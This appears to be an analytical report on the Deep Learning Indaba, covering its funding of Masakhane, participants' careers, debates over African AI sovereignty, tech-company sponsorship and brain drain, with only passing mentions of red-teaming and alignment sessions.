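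The Indaba has also helped Masakhane financially. The Lacuna Fund grant went to four or five projects (the Dakar report gives both numbers). The four named in the report covered machine translation, Nigerian languages, data in Portuguese and adapting language systems to new subjects, and the Masakhane Research Foundation was a key recipient in each. By 2025 Masakhane was listed among the Indaba's donors, which suggests that it had become an institution with its own resources.

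Other workshops have lasted without becoming separate organisations. A workshop on health data returned to Kigali after running in each of the three previous years, according to DS4Health's *A Full Day Workshop at Deep Learning Indaba* (2025). Lessons from another workshop, on responsible AI, informed a spring school that the United Nations University announced alongside IndabaX Uganda in March 2026. The school would teach students to simulate societies as many interacting agents and would move to a different African country each year.

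### Careers and companies

Devon Jarvis began studying machine learning as a volunteer at the first Indaba in 2017. He earned a doctorate at the University of the Witwatersrand, where he worked on mathematical models of how the brain applies concepts in new situations. He stayed in Africa and set up a computational neuroscience laboratory, one of the continent's first. When he was runner-up for the 2026 doctoral award, he said the honour reflected "the impact this community has had on my career".

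This is roughly the career the founders hoped to make possible, and Jarvis gives the Indaba some credit for it. But he also studied at one of Africa's strongest universities for machine learning, where two of the Indaba's founders worked, so he might well have gone into research without the event.

Everlyn Chimoto, who works at the African AI company Lelapa AI and at Riara University, won that year. Her thesis included a way of choosing training data for translation that kept 92% of the full performance with half the data, which matters for languages with little text and laboratories with few computers. Lelapa also took part in the start-up session in Dakar, as an established company. The Indaba and Lelapa share people and events, and African companies employ researchers with doctorates, but these connections do not show that the Indaba helped create Lelapa.

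The evidence is more direct for Amathambo AI, the hospital roster company that grew out of the Indaba's ideathon. Its founders won $10,000 in Google cloud credits in that contest, before the project was a company. They later won $38,000 from another funder, the Mandela Rhodes Foundation, and one of them joined a start-up programme in Britain. By the Indaba's account, they have collected more than a year of data with a public hospital in Gauteng, South Africa, to predict how many patients will arrive.

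Some of the other evidence that the Indaba helps careers is much weaker. Surveyed participants in Kigali gave it 4.5 out of 5 for shaping their ideas about study or work, but this measures what people felt soon after the event. The organisers cite percentages of teaching staff, research fellows and junior academics as evidence of a growing group of leaders, but none of these figures shows a change over time. They also cite Vukosi Marivate's election to a United Nations scientific panel on AI, but Marivate helped to found the Indaba and already had a doctorate at the time.

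### Who should get the credit

An obvious test of whether the Indaba has built research capacity would be to repeat the founders' count of papers at a leading conference. The Indaba's 2025 report does not include this count, although the organisers now plan to track attendees' publications. The raw data are available. The blog post *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025* (2026) uses the Scopus database to identify the countries of authors' institutions for ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. For NeurIPS, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed every accepted paper by institution and found research increasingly concentrated in Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco.

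A new count would have to report Africa's share of accepted papers as well as the number. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, so 50 papers with an author at an African institution would be a large increase from zero but still less than 1% of the total.

Even a clear rise would not show that the Indaba caused it. Data Science Africa has taught similar skills since before 2017, and Google had an AI laboratory in Accra by early 2019. Google also sponsors the Indaba, and its researchers lead keynotes, tutorials and workshops at the annual gathering, according to Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2025* (2025). A student might attend a Data Science Africa school, an IndabaX and a Google tutorial before publishing a first paper, and the organisers of all three could reasonably count that student as a success.

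Research on African languages has grown quickly, and several organisations have helped. Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues reviewed 735 papers from five years in *Charting the Landscape of African NLP*. They attributed the recent surge of interest to new language data, community-led projects and more funding, among other causes. Masakhane contributed to this growth, so the Indaba probably deserves some credit. But CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI and insights on data scaling* also names the Lacuna Fund, the African Next Voices project and Mozilla's Common Voice, which collects recorded speech. Some of the 735 papers may come from outside Africa, since the review selected them by language.

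Selection bias is an even bigger problem for the career stories. People who apply to the Indaba are already interested in machine learning, and for most of its history reviewers have chosen the applicants who looked most promising. Many of them would have done well without the Indaba. Mentoring and awards have the same problem, since mentoring goes to people who sought help and awards go to people who had already done excellent work.

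The Indaba acknowledges much of this. In its report on Dakar, it said it knew of participants' later studies and jobs only "anecdotally". In May 2026 it wrote that its deepest value lay in long-term effects on confidence, careers, leadership and institutions, and that these had not been "systematically evidenced". It now plans to record people's skills, confidence and career stage when they register, then survey alumni immediately after the gathering and again six and twelve months later. It also plans to ask local organisers whether their events continue, who else pays for them and whether the organisers stay.

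These surveys should be an improvement, but a year is a short time in a research career. Jarvis took nine years to get from volunteering to his award. Surveys of alumni alone also cannot show what would have happened without the Indaba. For that, the organisers would need to follow people who applied and did not get in. They could compare applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off, who should be similar. The lottery for places in Lagos allows an even better comparison, because chance decided which entrants could go.

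## What does African ownership of AI mean to participants, and how do they judge AI's benefits and harms?

The founders wanted Africans to be owners and shapers of AI, by which they mostly meant people able to build it and teach it. By 2026 the organisers were using a stronger term, "Sovereign Intelligence", as the theme for their Lagos gathering. The Deep Learning Indaba (2026) defined it as Africa's ability to build, look after and understand its own systems, data and scientific direction.

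This is still a definition about ability, so in one way little has changed since 2017. But the owner is now a whole continent, and sovereignty normally means having the final say. The definition leaves out computers, companies and laws. The sessions covered a wider range, as these examples from the Deep Learning Indaba's *Programme Details* (2026) and its *Accepted Workshops & Short Sessions* (2026) show:

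| What Africans might own | Example from the Lagos programme |
|---|---|
| Data | A Masakhane workshop on finding, digitising and licensing material in African languages |
| Computing | A tutorial on using processors hosted in Africa |
| Models | A talk on AfriqueLLM, a language model for 20 African languages |
| Research agenda | Vukosi Marivate's keynote on how to measure progress in African languages |
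| Companies | A pitching contest for start-ups |
| Policy and public services | A workshop on AI in digital public infrastructure |

### Owning one part and depending on others for the rest

People can own one of these things and still rely on foreigners for the others. The computing tutorial offered each participant a $5 credit to use graphics processors hosted in Africa, which its teachers described as sovereign infrastructure. But they also planned to cover CUDA, software for running programs on chips from the American company Nvidia. Another session, on running language models on phones, used Google's Gemma 3n or a small version of Qwen, a Chinese model. Someone who runs a model this way can keep their data on the phone, and no supplier can switch the model off, but they had no say in how its developers trained it.

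Adapting an existing model is a middle course, and David Adelani's talk on AfriqueLLM covered how to do this efficiently for African languages. Kate Kallot, who founded the African AI company Amini, asked "who should adapt to whom?" She answered that access to the best foreign models would not be enough, and that Africans also needed their own computing, energy, connections and trustworthy data. Amini builds such infrastructure, so Kallot has a commercial interest in this answer, but her point about dependence doesn't rely on that interest.

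Data is the part of AI that Africans most clearly own already. Abdulmumin (2026), one of the organisers of the Masakhane workshop, recalled that panellists there discussed the archives of African media organisations. One organisation in Kano, Nigeria, has more than 16 terabytes covering five years, and over 800 licensed organisations produce content in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Pidgin and other languages. Researchers cannot train models on these archives until the owners give them access, but owners who hand over copies may lose control of them. At a related session, participants suggested a compromise called data visitation, in which people label the data online without the data being moved. This would protect the broadcaster, but the people whose voices are in the recordings have a separate claim, and a panel on licences also discussed their consent.

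### What participants wanted from sovereignty

Sovereignty dominated conversation at a workshop in Lagos, according to *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape* (Nigatu, 2026). Hellina Nigatu, an Ethiopian researcher at Trinity College Dublin, helped to organise the workshop. Her first conclusion was that most current sovereignty efforts target data, while the problems run through the whole process of making AI. Participants also wanted control over computing, storage, research, policy and funding, and direct economic benefits for local communities. The demand for economic benefits goes well beyond the founders' idea of ownership.

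Workshop participants argued mainly about how fast African AI should develop. Some asked how China and India, which the Indaba's founders had also found encouraging, had apparently escaped the influence of their colonial past and advanced so far in AI. In Lagos, participants credited government investment, and panellists pointed out that some of the funded projects had harmed people and the environment. Others said the African AI community deserved "grace" to grow more slowly, led by its own communities and values. Another group wanted incentives for African businesses and investors so that less of the funding would come from the West.

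Nigatu presents this as a choice between rapid growth through private investment and slow growth centred on communities. The examples don't quite fit this choice, since participants credited the Asian successes to state spending. Public money could in principle pay for either kind of growth, and the harder question is probably who would decide how to spend it.

The organisers had also asked what is uniquely African about African AI. The answer could be the people, the languages, the location of the Indaba or a distinct set of values. Participants settled on three groups of values: relationality (roughly, the importance of relationships between people), cultural expression and communalism. By this standard, Nigatu wrote, only adding African languages to a large data collection is "borderline theatrical". These values are broad, and people on other continents hold them too, but Nigatu's own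 work shows more clearly what they might mean in practice. For a project on gender bias in machine translation, she and seven Ethiopian women students built tests directly in Amharic, Afan Oromo and Tigrinya instead of translating English ones. The students were paid researchers with mentors and access to computing, and the resulting datasets are open to everyone. The Indaba gave her its 2026 Maathai award for this work.

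Finally, Nigatu argued that Western standards make African data look scarcer than they are. Chris Emezue presented the African AI Atlas, a project that searched beyond the usual online repositories, such as Hugging Face, and found 7.5 times more data. People collecting data with unreliable power and internet connections have to improvise, and the results may not fit the formats that AI developers expect. The Atlas finding is good evidence that the usual counts miss a lot of data, but weaker evidence of how much more developers could use, because Nigatu does not say what was counted and some of the extra data may lack labels or a clear licence.

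Chasi, the founder of the start-up ARCHV, had made a more commercial argument in her letter to the community a month before the gathering. She wrote that African developers need to get better at showing that people want what they build. In her view, they should find out what people already do and make it easier, or "others will step into the gap". She praised companies such as Cassava Technologies for selling computing power in local currencies, which means customers do not have to find dollars.

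Chasi also warned against claiming sovereignty while ignoring other people's rights. Some developers take a model whose licence forbids commercial use, add a few layers and release the result under a more permissive licence. She wrote that they should not be surprised if the large companies that trained the original pursue them. Her point is fair because a community that wants outsiders to respect its data licences has to respect theirs. Her example also shows that developers only partly own what they build from someone else's model. Chasi and Nigatu agree that people use the word "sovereignty" too loosely. They differ mainly in emphasis. Chasi worries more that Africans will build things nobody uses, while Nigatu worries more that they will build useful things on someone else's terms.

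### Hopes for AI, and doubts about them

Speakers and sponsors hoped most for better health care, farming and language technology. Google researchers taught a tutorial on redesigning proteins to withstand heat, so that vaccines and insulin might survive where refrigeration is unreliable. In Kigali, Microsoft Research (2025) presented its work on assistants that let small farmers in Kenya and India ask questions by voice, text or video in languages such as Kikuyu and Swahili. Start-ups in Lagos also showed education products. In a keynote, Catherine Nakalembe described how AI and satellite images could help map informal settlements, track crop failure and warn of cyclones.

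But Nakalembe's main subject was why such systems often fail in Africa. Developers mostly build them in richer countries, and she warned of tools "that work for Illinois but fail in Nandi", a county in Kenya. She proposed retraining models for local conditions, testing them there and then making them part of government ministries' routine decisions. The organisers of a climate workshop wrote more bluntly that most African innovations in their field never reach the communities they are meant for, leaving "a graveyard of technically sound prototypes".

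Abeba Birhane had drawn a harsher conclusion after the Dakar gathering. Birhane chaired the Indaba's awards programme in 2023–24 and wrote *The future of AI in Africa, built by Africans, that benefits Africans* (2024) as a letter to the community. She was proud of its talent but thought it needed more self-criticism. She argued that many of AI's benefits are only potential and "may actually never come", while the harms are already here. She listed systems that reproduce social injustice, heavy energy and water use, dubious data harvesting and exploitative labour. African communities often suffer most when AI fails. She asked members whether their own work might give "the facade of benefits" while serving authoritarian governments or large technology companies.

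The climate organisers and Birhane agree that many promised benefits have not arrived, but they disagree about why. The organisers said the science was sound but the routes to wider use were missing, so the remedy is more funding, partnerships and links with government. Birhane thinks the problem is partly how companies make AI and whom it serves, so wider use could make things worse. Both could be right about different systems. Better delivery would help a village that never receives flood warnings, but it would not solve the problem of a government using accurate face recognition to watch its critics. Birhane's letter makes general claims without examples or citations, so it is more useful for raising questions about each project than as evidence about any of them.

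Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, gave a keynote in Lagos called "Who defines AI, and whose interests does it serve?" According to the programme, she planned to show that a small group with concentrated interests largely controls how AI advances, and that this puts influence and market position ahead of measurable benefits to people. Rabothata (2026), a doctoral student in the audience, took away much the same message, though she gave the speaker's name as Melanie Mitchell, a different AI researcher.

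The Indaba's chair had made a broader version of this argument several years earlier. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argued that the AI industry repeats patterns of power from the colonial period. Their examples included biased automated decisions, low pay for data labellers in former colonies, and companies that test risky products where legal protection is weak, as Cambridge Analytica did with tools for influencing voters in Kenyan and Nigerian elections. They also noted that richer countries dominate the writing of AI rules. They recommended that AI researchers examine the politics of their technical choices, that people in powerful institutions learn from those outside them, and that affected communities gain more power to organise and object.

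Comparing AI to colonialism helps people notice who takes the risk and who gets the profit, but it helps less with choosing a remedy, because low pay for data workers and a biased loan system require different action. African governments and companies can also exploit Africans, and local ownership would not stop them.

### Trust, testing and extreme risks

In a lecture in Johannesburg in September 2026, which Wits University's *Trust ís the technology* (2026) reported, Mohamed described two futures for an engineering student graduating in 2046. In one, she relies on advanced AI from elsewhere and has no real way to question it. In the other, researchers develop AI locally, communities help to shape it, and their objections can change it. The AI is about equally good in both. For Mohamed, the difference is whether people keep the power to decide, which is perhaps the clearest meaning anyone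 in the Indaba has given to ownership.

He told the audience that Africa has no independent institution to test the AI used in its schools, clinics, courts and weather services and publish the results. He proposed three new bodies:

- an institute that tests AI systems in local conditions
- a national observatory that records where and when organisations put them into use
- a public-interest laboratory that builds AI, because "you cannot evaluate what you cannot make".

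Mohamed said he thought the testing should happen outside the companies because he is a research director at one of them, Google DeepMind. The proposals are sensible, but he would need to find funding for them. An institute that took most of its money from AI developers would struggle to persuade people that it was independent.

The Indaba's programme already includes some of this testing work. Marivate argued in a keynote that many tests of language models assume standard spelling and plentiful data, so a good score may be a poor measure of how well a model serves speakers of an African language. The fourth TrustAI workshop, listed by Google Research (2026), examined how far developers can trust "LLM-as-judges", language models that grade the answers of other models. This matters especially for African languages, because a judge that is weak in Hausa may miss serious mistakes in it. A three-hour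 workshop taught red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system behave harmfully, and how to adapt it to African languages and uses.

Extreme risks from AI have only a small place in these programmes. One of the eight tutorials in the Deep Learning Indaba's *Accepted Tutorials & Skill Sessions* (2026) was about alignment, the effort to make AI behave as people intend. Its teachers planned to explain how a system can learn the wrong goal and how developers train models on human preferences, and to cover diverse cultural values and languages with little data. They listed "superalignment", which concerns systems more capable than people, only among the open problems at the end. None of the 12 accepted tutorials and skills sessions mentions human extinction in its description.

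People from the AI industry led sessions that discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A Google DeepMind researcher held two question-and-answer sessions on what AGI would mean for the world. A mentor who had worked on Google's Gemini models invited participants to discuss AGI's effects on their communities. Marivate's *The Deep Learning Indaba is, and always will be, its people* (2026) lists AI safety among the week's topics, along with computing sovereignty and careful data collection. Most of the safety sessions concerned failures that people can already find and test for.

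### Can technology companies pay for independence?

Large American technology companies have helped to fund the Indaba from the start, although many of its members want Africa to depend on them less. Gershgorn (2019), in *Africa Is Building an A.I. Industry That Doesn't Look Like Silicon Valley*, named Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the funders but found the organisers "adamant about creating a new, distinct field of research". Some funders describe the Indaba's purpose differently from its founders. In comments published by the Deep Learning Indaba, Microsoft praised its role in strengthening Africa's "AI talent pipeline", and the Gates Foundation said it helped to speed up the spread of AI. Wider use of AI might bring benefits, but it could also leave more Africans as receivers of foreign technology, which is what the founders set out to change.

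Technology companies are connected to the Indaba by more than money. On its page about the Lagos gathering, Google Research listed the Indaba's sponsorship chair, awards chair and two trustees, Mohamed and Ulrich Paquet. It also listed a workshop on building AI agents in Africa "without Frontier-Model Dependency", although Google sells frontier models. The panel at Cassava's sponsor session on "sovereign compute" included Microsoft's head of government affairs for Africa.

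The Indaba replies that its money comes from many donors. This protects it from any single donor's threat to withdraw, but less so from interests that donors share, and most of its best-known donors are foreign companies and foundations. Critics face the same problem with their own funding. Nigatu's laboratory in Dublin, for example, lists the MacArthur Foundation and Luminate among its funders.

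The organisers gave Mitchell a keynote, made Birhane chair of an awards programme and awarded Nigatu a prize, which is better evidence of independence. Sponsors evidently do not keep sharp criticism off the programme. But a company could tolerate criticism and still gain recruits, customers and a good reputation, so this doesn't show whether its money affects what people choose to work on. Mohamed's argument for testing AI outside the companies also applies to the Indaba, since he chairs it while working for Google DeepMind.

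### Leaving, staying and coming back

The 2026 programme still had plenty to encourage the view that a career that matters means leaving Africa, which had worried Mohamed in 2017. At one session, staff and students from Mila, a research institute in Quebec, explained how to apply for a master's degree or doctorate with its professors. Some of them help select the applicants. Another session, on doing research with little institutional support, presented as successes people who had reached "world-class" doctoral programmes and large technology companies.

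This help is valuable to individuals, and it may also benefit African research, because people abroad can supervise students, share computing power and work on African problems. Adelani, who spoke at the Mila session, is a professor affiliated with the institute and builds models for African languages. Rabothata was delighted to discuss one of his tests with him because she is developing a similar one for South African languages. Bringing emigrants back for a week each year probably recovers some of what is lost when they leave.

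Some of the mentors had returned for good or were about to. One had spent 15 years building computer systems in Silicon Valley and now ran an African AI infrastructure company. Another had taken a doctorate in Germany and won a fellowship to move to a South African university. Others, like Devon Jarvis, had stayed and set up laboratories at home. These cases are encouraging, but the organisers chose the mentors, and people who return are more likely to volunteer. The size of the loss depends on how many participants leave, how many come back and whether local employers could have offered them comparable work. Better local jobs also depend on someone paying for the computers and salaries.

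### A voice in policy

The Indaba is mainly a research community, but politicians and international bodies take an interest in it. The Lagos programme included welcoming remarks by Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister of communications, and a talk by Brando Okolo of the African Union Development Agency on how AI communities can last. Their presence shows that the Indaba has access to officials, but it doesn't show that the Indaba has changed any law or budget.

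The Indaba's members have more direct influence as individuals. Marivate, one of its founders, sits on the United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI and on the African AI Council of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments. He left the Indaba's board in December 2025 and does not hold the UN seat on its behalf. But the seat makes him one of the people advising governments about AI, and he has long argued against it being "dumped on the continent", in the words of *An Indaba to Advance Data Talent*.
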